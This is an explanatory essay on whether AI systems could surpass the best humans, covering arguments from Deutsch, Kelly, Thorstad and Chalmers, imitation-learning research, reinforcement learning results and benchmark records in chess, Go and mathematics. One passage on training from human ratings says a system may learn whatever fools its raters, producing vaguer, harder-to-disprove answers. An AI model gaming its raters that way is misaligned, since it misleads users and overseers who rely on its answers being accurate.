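The ability to copy AI systems may matter most. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up two terabytes, which a fast network link can send in under half an hour, while training another human expert takes more than twenty years. In an essay covered by the Russian article *Что будет после AGI* (2026), Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind estimates that, allowing for physical and economic limits, the number of AI agents people can run could grow more than a thousandfold by 2030 and more than a billionfold within a decade. Speed and numbers alone might then be enough for some forms of superintelligence, though he doesn't think they guarantee every ability it would need.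 Large groups of agents also lose effort to coordination and pass on one another's errors, and copies of one system would share its blind spots.

The human brain evolved under restrictions that engineers don't face. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. The adult brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and for most of human history people had to hunt or gather the food that supplied it. Time was also short by evolutionary standards, since the brain roughly tripled in size over two or three million years, or around 100,000 generations. Engineers can fill a building with processors, connect it to a power station and scrap a design that fails.

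McDermott doubted that AI++ was possible, but said it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. People began farming about 12,000 years ago, too recently for their brains to have changed much since, so they probably built civilisation with something close to the first brain that could do it.

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, David Deutsch (2019) argues instead that people could think creatively long before civilisation, but that their cultures suppressed new ideas for hundreds of thousands of years. Since hardly anyone benefited from innovation, he says, the brain evolved to preserve knowledge rather than create it. If he is right, evolution is even less likely to have produced the best possible inventor by accident.

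### Could a machine think of something that humans could not?

Deutsch would deny that a machine could be a better kind of inventor than a human. He holds that all thinkers create explanations in fundamentally the same way, by guessing and criticising their guesses. Thinking is a form of computation, and any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything that a general AI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity".

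The universality of computation also convinces Deutsch that general AI is possible, as he explains in an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website. Sam Altman asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

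This view allows for a machine that thinks exactly as a person does but runs 1,000 times faster. A year contains about 8,766 hours, so the machine would do a year's thinking in under nine hours and a forty-year career's worth in about fifteen days. Although it would never have a thought that a person couldn't have had, a scientist competing with it would find each morning that it had done more than a year's work overnight.

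Deutsch concedes all of this. He denies only that the machine would be different in kind and that its lead would have to last. Chalmers also distinguishes speed from intelligence, but he thinks enough speed would have much the same effect as greater intelligence. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, and compares the gap between it and humans to the gap between humans and dogs.

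Whether people could catch up depends on technology that doesn't exist. Deutsch argues that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. In *David Deutsch*, an episode of his podcast, Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. Someone can move an AI system's files to faster hardware, but nobody knows how to make a neuron fire 1,000 times faster. Chalmers expects any mind that keeps a biological core to fall behind eventually. He also counts a person with computing implants as partly artificial, so on his terms, people who kept up with the machines would themselves have become AI+.

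Deutsch's inference from computing to understanding is also open to question. A contributor to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that a child in kindergarten could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, which is enough to carry out any computation. The child wouldn't know what the computation was for, and couldn't work it out again after forgetting it. Deutsch needs the further claim that people could *understand* any explanation, given enough time and memory.

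Between 21% and 24% of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, where they struggled with tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked Deutsch whether these people could explain quantum computing, and Deutsch said yes. Apart from cases such as brain damage, he attributes differences between people to culture and to what they want to learn, not to their hardware. Patel found a difference in cognitive ability more likely. The case for superhuman AI doesn't depend on who is right. If people with the same potential can differ this much in what they manage to explain, a machine with no greater potential could still far surpass the best human.

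There is a little evidence on whether people can follow a superhuman machine's ideas. The physicist Mario Krenn, of the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists no longer understand, according to 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026). He hopes tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, will break these solutions into manageable pieces.

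Been Kim of Google DeepMind has tried to teach people a machine's chess ideas. She selected concepts new to people that were used by AlphaZero, a superhuman game-playing system, and checked that a weaker neural network could learn them. She then showed grandmasters positions from games in which AlphaZero had applied them. The grandmasters became more accurate on chess puzzles, and their comments suggested that they partly understood what AlphaZero was doing. This gives Deutsch some support, since the ideas weren't beyond human understanding. But the grandmasters were among the best players in the world and needed a carefully designed course to understand part of what AlphaZero had found. Kim also notes that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science.

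### Is there one scale to be at the top of?

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects to the very comparison between humans and machines. He argues that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, and that no one can rank minds along a single line. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody thinks squirrels are cleverer than people. Steven Pinker similarly told Walker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, that intelligence is a gadget that solves certain problems in certain environments, but perhaps not other problems in other environments.

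Kelly is right that many pairs of minds can't be ranked, but some can. If one mind is at least as good as another at every kind of thinking and better at some, it is more capable on any reasonable scale. A machine could be more capable than humans in this sense even if no one can say whether a dolphin is cleverer than a parrot. A machine could also be superhuman at science without matching a squirrel's memory for where it buried its acorns.

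Kelly predicts that no single machine will do everything better than a person, because designers have to make trade-offs. He compares this to physical work, where machines as a class can outdo the human body but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. Trade-offs do apply between designs with the same resources, but a machine with a million times the power supply of a brain can be less efficient at every task and still do each one better. It could also contain many specialised parts. Kelly accepts that people will build such combinations and that some will be more complex than human minds, though he expects them to be more strange than superior.

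Kelly then asks the question that a believer in a human ceiling would need to answer: "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He argues that every physical quantity, including temperature, has a limit, so intelligence must have one too. But machines could surpass humans without having infinite intelligence. Temperature may well have a maximum, but a human body at 37°C is nowhere near it. Kelly also says that calculators and search engines already exceed people in arithmetic and memory, so by his own account humans aren't at the maximum in those dimensions, and he gives no reason to think they are in the others.

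### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* makes the most detailed case for doubting that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that ideas become harder to find as research proceeds, just as the fish left in a pond are harder to catch once the easy ones are gone. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of the research behind it fell eighteenfold.

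Thorstad also argues that improvements in hardware bring diminishing returns. Neil Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, and found that performance in each field improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially. Thorstad notes that chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

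The result depends partly on the scale. Researchers measured chess and Go by Elo rating, on which every 400 extra points multiply a player's odds of winning by about ten. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers, who argues for an intelligence explosion, admits that such an argument can succeed on one scale and fail on a logarithmic version of it. Thorstad challenges his opponents to produce a plausible measure that grows exponentially. Task horizons are a candidate, though a system that can do jobs twice as long isn't necessarily twice as intelligent.

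A formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad criticises, helps to separate slow growth from a ceiling:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty

Suppose that AI systems do the designing, so that effort rises in proportion to their intelligence, I. What happens next depends on the difficulty of each further improvement:

- If difficulty falls in proportion to 1/I, the rate of improvement is proportional to I², and intelligence approaches infinity at a finite date.
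- If difficulty stays the same, the rate is proportional to I, and growth is exponential.
- If difficulty rises in proportion to I, the rate is constant, and growth follows a straight line.
- If difficulty rises in proportion to I², the rate is proportional to 1/I, and intelligence grows like the square root of time.

Bostrom supported the first case with the history of computer chips. Thorstad replies that Bostrom left out the huge increase in research effort, and that the record suggests progress is getting harder once that effort is counted. This is a strong objection to an intelligence explosion. But in the last two cases, intelligence still passes any given level, though it takes longer.

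Growth stops only if returns shrink fast enough. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, which compound to a total approaching about 21%. Machines that began at the level of the best human would therefore stall about a fifth above it, though what a fifth means depends on the scale used. Humans would be the ceiling only if returns fell to zero at exactly the human level, and nothing in drug discovery or chip manufacture suggests that they would.

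A parody that Chalmers heard from a teacher at Berkeley shows when returns might shrink that fast. The teacher said that if a superteacher could train even better teachers, there ought to be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, and Chalmers suggests that the capacity of the pupils' brains would limit the gains. AI designers, however, can increase the capacity of the systems they build.

Thorstad also warns against extrapolating from growth curves. In 1960, some researchers fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations has projected a peak of about 11 billion. But population was 1.6 billion in 1900, so a curve that flattens can still end far above where it started. Thorstad doesn't deny that AI could do the same. He grants for the sake of argument that it may approach human intelligence, and says that diminishing returns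 may be no great threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

### Limits that the world sets

Some problems would be too hard for any mind. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measurement grow until the forecast is useless. If errors doubled every two days, measurements 1,000 times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about twenty days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. In the real atmosphere, better measurements help even less because the smallest errors grow fastest, and meteorologists think detailed forecasts can't go much beyond two weeks.

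This limit applies equally to humans and machines, and it lies well above what a person can do without a computer. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), the computer scientist Hector Zenil includes such limits in his definition of superintelligence. A superintelligent system would predict perfectly wherever prediction is possible, but it could not predict truly random events. Humans do not meet that standard, so there is room for a system to exceed them.

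The investor Martin Casado draws a stronger conclusion from the world's complexity. "The only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe," he says in a clip that Liron Shapira discusses in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*. Shapira, who disagrees with him, takes him to mean that the difficulty of simulating the world will keep AI from becoming a superhuman engineer. But human engineers don't simulate the universe either. They design bridges with simplified models and safety margins, and a machine could use better models and smaller margins.

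Hard computational problems are similar. Deutsch mentioned to Patel that many travelling salesperson problems would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 possible round trips, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need almost two years to try them all. Because the number of trips grows so quickly with each added city, a computer 1,000 times faster could handle only 22 cities in the same time.

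Better methods gain much more. Mathematicians have found a route through one set of 85,900 points and proved it is the shortest, without checking every route. In most practical cases, a nearly shortest route is good enough. So the difficulty of the worst cases doesn't stop one mind from being much better than another at the cases that come up. An intelligent machine might improve most by finding methods people have missed.

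The need for experiments is a more serious limit on rapid progress. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that cells grow at their own pace, and that physicists 1,000 times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations run faster than the things they represent only because they leave something out, so somebody still has to test them against reality.

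History suggests that good thinking can shorten the wait but not remove it. Ancient Athenians rejected the idea that the Earth moves round the Sun because the stars would then appear to shift during the year. Astronomers first measured that shift in 1838, about 2,000 years later, as the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Michael Nielsen* recounts. They had long since accepted that the Earth moves, based on other evidence.

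A week-long cell culture would feel like a 19-year wait to a machine that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person. Suppose that a research project takes a human scientist a year, and that a tenth of that time is spent waiting for experiments. The machine would do all the thinking in about eight hours but would still wait 36 and a half days for results, so the project would take it about 37 days. Thorstad makes the same point about algorithms. If a tenth of an algorithm's steps can't be sped up, the whole can become at most ten times faster.

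## Can a system trained on human data exceed the humans it learned from?

Training on human data might keep machines at the human level even if no law of nature does. Language models begin their training by predicting text, most of which people wrote. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training program adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. A perfect predictor of human writing would write as people do, mistakes included, so by this argument a model could match the people it learned from but never exceed them.

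Imitation learning means learning by copying an expert's choices. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) reports a proposal to view language models as imitation learners, with their training text as expert demonstrations. Engineers do not usually expect an imitator to beat its expert, according to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025).

In one setting, a model's expected score provably cannot exceed that of the best human it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) considers a group of experts who answer the same questions, and a model that learns exactly how often they give each answer. If the model answers with those frequencies, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot be higher than the best of them. For example, if three experts score 50%, 60% and 70%, the model's expected score is 60%. The proof assumes that the model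 copies the experts' frequencies, that every expert contributes equally to every question, and that the model learns only from the experts' answers. If any of these assumptions fails, a model can outscore the best expert.

### Averaging out errors

Suppose that 11 judges answer yes/no questions independently, and each is right 60% of the time. Their majority is right whenever at least six of them are:

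P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), summed from k = 6 to 11, ≈ 0.75

If 11 judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such judges, it would be right about 98% of the time.

A model can give the majority's answer without a vote. If it learned from many such judges, it would give the right answer to each question a probability of about 0.6. Programs that run language models can adjust these probabilities using a setting called temperature, T. They raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, the model is right 60% of the time, like the judges. This rises to 0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%, at T = 0.5 and to 98% at T = 0.1. When T is near zero, the model almost always gives the most common answer.

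Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained small models to predict the next character in records of games from the website Lichess. The models never saw a board, and nobody told them the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and a third from players up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their data. The third model did not surpass the players it learned from.

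Weak players make many sensible moves and occasional blunders, but they blunder in different places. Lowering the temperature removed many of those blunders and raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. The stronger players' moves were also less varied, so averaging had less to correct. Lichess gives newcomers a provisional rating of 1500, so these were ordinary players. The researchers say the experiment is not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert.

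Averaging fails when people make the same mistakes. Suppose that on 60% of questions each judge is right 90% of the time, and that on the other 40% a common misconception cuts this to 15%. Each judge still scores 60% overall. The majority is almost always right on the first group of questions and almost always wrong on the second, so it also scores about 60%, and adding more judges would not help.

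Scattered errors do much less harm. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented facts about fictional people and places, then trained a model on statements by 100 simulated experts who each had only 20% of the facts right. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Each expert's errors were random, so the right answer was usually more common than any particular wrong one.

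### Combining what different people know

Specialists can help a model answer correctly even when most people share a misconception, as long as the specialists write most of the text on their subject. Suppose that a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. On a test that covers both fields equally, each scores 70%. If the lawyer wrote 80% of the text about law and the cryptographer wrote 80% of the text about cryptography, a model that copied their frequencies would score 82% (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%), beating both of them without any change of temperature.

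Abreu and colleagues proved that a model trained on two experts can outperform both only if the expert who writes more on a question is more likely to be right, on average across the test. They then simulated experts who each knew as little as 1% of the facts. The model's answers were nearly all correct when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

This explains how a chatbot can discuss more subjects than any one person, but somebody already knew each answer. Combining facts that no single person holds together is harder. One expert might know where a woman was born, and another who governs that town, while neither can say who governs her birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on the separate facts and on 80,000 worked combinations from within single experts' fields, then asked it questions that required combining facts from different experts. It got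 34% right, against 20% for a simple guessing rule. When the model could write down the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60% right.

That experiment used artificial facts and a small model. In November 2025, *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a sceptical forum post, could still argue that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field. By July 2026, an AI system had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, was impressed that the disproof connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related. The system seems to have combined knowledge that no one person had put together. The disproof can't show what imitation alone achieves, though, because developers now train their strongest mathematical systems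 on results as well as text.

### Learning from results

The imitation argument depends on the training data consisting of human answers, but some data record facts instead. Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI system that tells from a picture of the retina whether someone smokes. The system learned from pictures paired with facts about the patients, so doctors' inability to see the difference did not limit it.

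A system can also generate its own results. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, learned the board game Go without any human games:

1. A neural network with random settings looks at a position, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search program uses the network to explore possible continuations. This usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
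3. The system plays whole games against itself in this way, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the search's choices and its estimates towards the actual results.
5. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

AlphaGo Zero still learned by imitation, but it imitated a stronger version of itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

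Go suits self-play because a computer can play millions of games quickly and the rules determine exactly who won. The video game StarCraft II was harder. DeepMind's AlphaStar had to imitate a large set of human games before self-play could work, and then needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of play to reach the top league. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* compares this with a deliberately generous estimate of 23 years for a human professional, which means people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. Needing so much play is a serious weakness in the method, but it doesn't limit the level the method can reach.

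Developers apply a similar idea to language models through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks the outcome, for example by comparing an answer with the known solution or by running tests on computer code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with an older method that trains a model to produce answers people say they prefer. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, received one reward for a correct final answer and another for the right format, according to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026). Nobody graded the reasoning that led to the answer, so the model could reason in ways that no person had demonstrated.

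In a common version of the method, the model writes several answers to one problem and each receives a reward, r, of 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. The program then calculates an "advantage" for each answer:

A = (r − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If two answers out of eight are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

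### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Training can reinforce a right answer only after the model has found one, so some researchers suspect that this method only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

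They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original "base" models caught up as the number of attempts grew, and usually overtook them. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solved as they trained it for longer.

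| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training quadrupled a model's single-attempt score on its training problems but slightly reduced the number it could solve at all. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others.

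Lucky guesses could explain part of this. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts, the most Yue and colleagues allowed on that test. They checked by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For five of the six AIME problems they could judge, the base model had produced at least one sound solution. Six is a small sample, but the pattern was the same in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test.

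Yue and colleagues attribute the difference from AlphaGo Zero to the number of possible moves. A language model can write so many different texts that random exploration would almost never reach a right answer, so it has to start from what it learned by imitation, and most of its attempts stay close to that starting point. Yue and colleagues also found that a model could go beyond its base model by learning from a stronger model's written solutions.

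In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome groups in which every answer is wrong. They gave each model 256 attempts at every problem to find those at the edge of its ability. They then trained it on a stronger teacher's solutions to about 20 of those problems, applied ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the process twice. Across five models, the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

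This shows that a base model's limit can be raised, possibly with only a little help. It does not refute Yue and colleagues, who had already found that a teacher's solutions can raise the limit. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer and more carefully controlled reinforcement learning raised it, which would challenge Yue and colleagues more directly.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) examines where the improvement comes from by comparing a base model with its trained version on 120 AIME problems. The base model solved 10.0% on a single attempt and the trained one 19.3%. The researchers then let the base model write the text, but substituted the trained model's most probable next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and raised the score to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the full gain. Just making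 the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model habitually did, produced 35% of the gain.

So the trained model differed from its base in a few decisions, but the base model could not make those decisions just by favouring the answers to which it already gave the highest probability. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues favoured those answers, much as a low temperature does, they saw no consistent improvement on the AIME problems. Reinforcement learning must therefore do more than pick the most probable answers the model learned from people, even if it mostly selects from things the model could already write.

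Yue and colleagues have the better evidence so far on the narrow question. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems seems to add little to what a small model can solve in hundreds of attempts. But that limit is relative to the base model, and nothing shows that the base model's best attempt in 256 is worse than the best human's.

Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has to complete a five-step job, and its chance of success at each step is 9.9%, the rate Qwen2.5-7B had on its training problems before reinforcement learning. It would complete the job about once in 105,000 attempts. At 42.5% per step, the rate after training, it would succeed about once in 72 attempts, which is a new ability for anyone who needs the job done. A person who gets 256 answers from the base model also still has to know which one is right.

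### Work with no cheap check

Ord objects that most work offers no such check. In July 2026 he argued that reasoning models had transformed mathematics and programming because developers could repeatedly have them attempt a problem, check the answer and reinforce what worked. He said an AI system learning to run a café this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. His number is reasonable, since Yue and colleagues used 128 problems with eight answers each at every training step, which required about 460,000 checked answers over 450 steps. A computer can check that many sums in minutes, but finding out whether a café makes money takes months.

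Some of this work also leaves few records for a system to imitate. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* cites psychotherapy, which therapists rarely record because it is private, and private business negotiations.

As a partial substitute for a check, developers can train a system on people's ratings of its answers. Because it is often easier to recognise good work than to produce it, the system may come to write better than its raters, but it will also learn whatever fools them. Ord complains that current models produce answers that users find convincing, and suspects that the answers are becoming vaguer and harder to disprove rather than more accurate. Developers can also use simulators, but these are limited to what their designers thought of, such as the kinds of customers who might visit a café.

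Skills from checkable tasks might also carry over to other work. Qwen2.5-7B's score on mathematics problems outside its training set rose from 34.5% to 76.3% after its 450 steps, but this shows transfer only within mathematics. The later experiments by Cai and colleagues and Zhang, Lu and colleagues also used problems with known answers, so they don't address Ord's objection. The Erdős result doesn't address it either, because mathematicians can check a proof. Ord considers it a greater achievement to choose worthwhile questions or invent a new branch of mathematics, and he saw no sign that AI systems could do that.

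The imitation argument therefore still applies to tasks where people make the same errors, no combination of their knowledge contains the answer, and results are slow, rare or hard to interpret. Examples include setting a company's strategy for the next decade and judging the long-term effects of a new law. Even on these tasks, a system could outperform most practitioners by drawing on the best specialists in every field and avoiding their individual lapses. But it couldn't use imitation to correct a mistake that all the specialists make.

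This is a limit on a method of training, and it depends on how many examples the method needs. People learn to run cafés after seeing a few, and a machine that learned as efficiently would not need 100,000 failures either.

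## Where have AI systems passed the best humans, and where have they not?

If easy checking lets a system surpass its human teachers, machines should have gone furthest in fields where a computer can tell who won or whether an answer is right. Board games are the easiest to check and have the longest record.

### Chess and Go

On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another, a chess beginner has about 800 points, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) traces how chess programs crossed that range. The first complete chess program, written around 1957, played at about 800. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one short match can't show which player is stronger. Better evidence came in 2006, when a program called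 Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, above the human record at the time, Kasparov's 2851. By July 2020, the best program was rated 3558.

The Elo formula turns a gap in ratings into an expected score. Between the best program of 2020 and Carlsen at his peak, the gap is 676 points:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−676/400)) ≈ 0.98

Carlsen would score about two points in 100 games, with each draw worth half a point. This estimate is rough because programs on the Swedish list mainly play other programs, so their ratings may not match the human scale exactly.

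If human ability were a natural limit, progress should have slowed as programs approached it. Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006, and about 47 from 2006 to 2020. The 1957 rating is shaky, because AI Impacts took it from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source. A forum post, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, starts from a 1984 rating of 1631 on the Swedish list itself, which gives a gain of about 58 points a year up to 2006. On those figures, progress continued after machines passed the best humans, but about a fifth more slowly.

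Go programs played better than human beginners by 1987, according to Grace (2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). Thirty years later, in May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world. A version announced that October won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke. By the Elo formula, that is a gain of about 363 points in five months, so Go programs did not slow down when they reached the champion's level.

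The time machines take to go from weak to excellent human performance varies widely. It was about 49 years in chess and over 30 in Go. For sorting ImageNet photographs, AI Impacts (2020) gives only three years from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. In mathematics, high-school problems were still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, according to *FrontierMath*, an announcement by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models. Within two years, an AI system had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. Good expected the step from an ordinary mind to a Newton to be small, which fits mathematics better than chess. The half century in chess shows that the human range can be wide, at least for the methods of the time.

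### Tests with a top mark

Unlike chess ratings, most AI tests have a maximum score. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that professional mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. The problems can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. When the set launched in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%. QbitAI reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the set saturated, meaning that scores on it no longer distinguished the best systems.

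The human comparison for each problem is a specialist in its field. Hardly any mathematician could solve problems across so many fields, so on this kind of task Astra probably has a wider range than any one expert. But every problem has a definite answer that its author already knew.

OpenAI also had an interest in the result. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch used at the time, along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had kept back. If OpenAI's access had inflated the score, we would expect the model to do better on the 28. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and Astra is a later model.

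Once a system scores close to 100% on a test, the test can't show how much more the system could do. A system that can only just solve the hardest problem and one that could solve problems a hundred times harder would both score 100%. Errors in the test also matter more near the top. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another 7, according to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Before then, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly might not have scored 100%.

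A test on which humans already score 100% can show that a machine is worse than people or has caught up, but not that it is better. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, is one such test. The player enters an unfamiliar, game-like environment without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve every environment, though one person may not be able to solve them all. The best AI model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, as the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5*.

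On 3 September, the foundation published two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model was the same, but the harness was different. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and can help it keep track of what has happened so far. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. The higher one comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage the information a model keeps in view.

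The 62.7% score is the fairer one for comparing Astra with other models, but the 99.9% score is the relevant one for judging whether any AI system can do what people do on this test, because people also use their own memory. OpenAI says Astra saturates the test, while the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Even the higher score shows only that Astra has matched people at learning small games.

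### Problems that nobody has solved

Open research problems are a better measure of how far machines can go, since mathematicians will not run out of harder ones. The usual test is now the hundreds of problems Erdős left behind. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports that in January 2026 Tao, a mathematician, thought AI tools could solve only 1% or 2% of the open ones with minimal human help. A database of attempts showed the same success rate, and most of the successes were on easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

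Much stronger results followed in May, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. A week later, human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the three-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. He said he had found it using Claude Fable 5.

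Ability is hard to measure from announcements like these. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set out objections that Tao raised in a lecture. Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate. They often don't disclose what the attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped. It can also be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, adds that many of the ones AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for the unit distance conjecture and two others, which were famous in their fields, and calls their solution a watershed.

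Bloom and Epoch therefore built a test with a fixed list of 68 conjectures, which Bloom thought were the hardest and most interesting of 652 open problems. A solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

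Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68 problems, in 15 and 16 hours. Four other leading models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts but solved each of two others in only one of three, so a single attempt can miss a problem that the model can solve. The five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing, or about $44,000 each.

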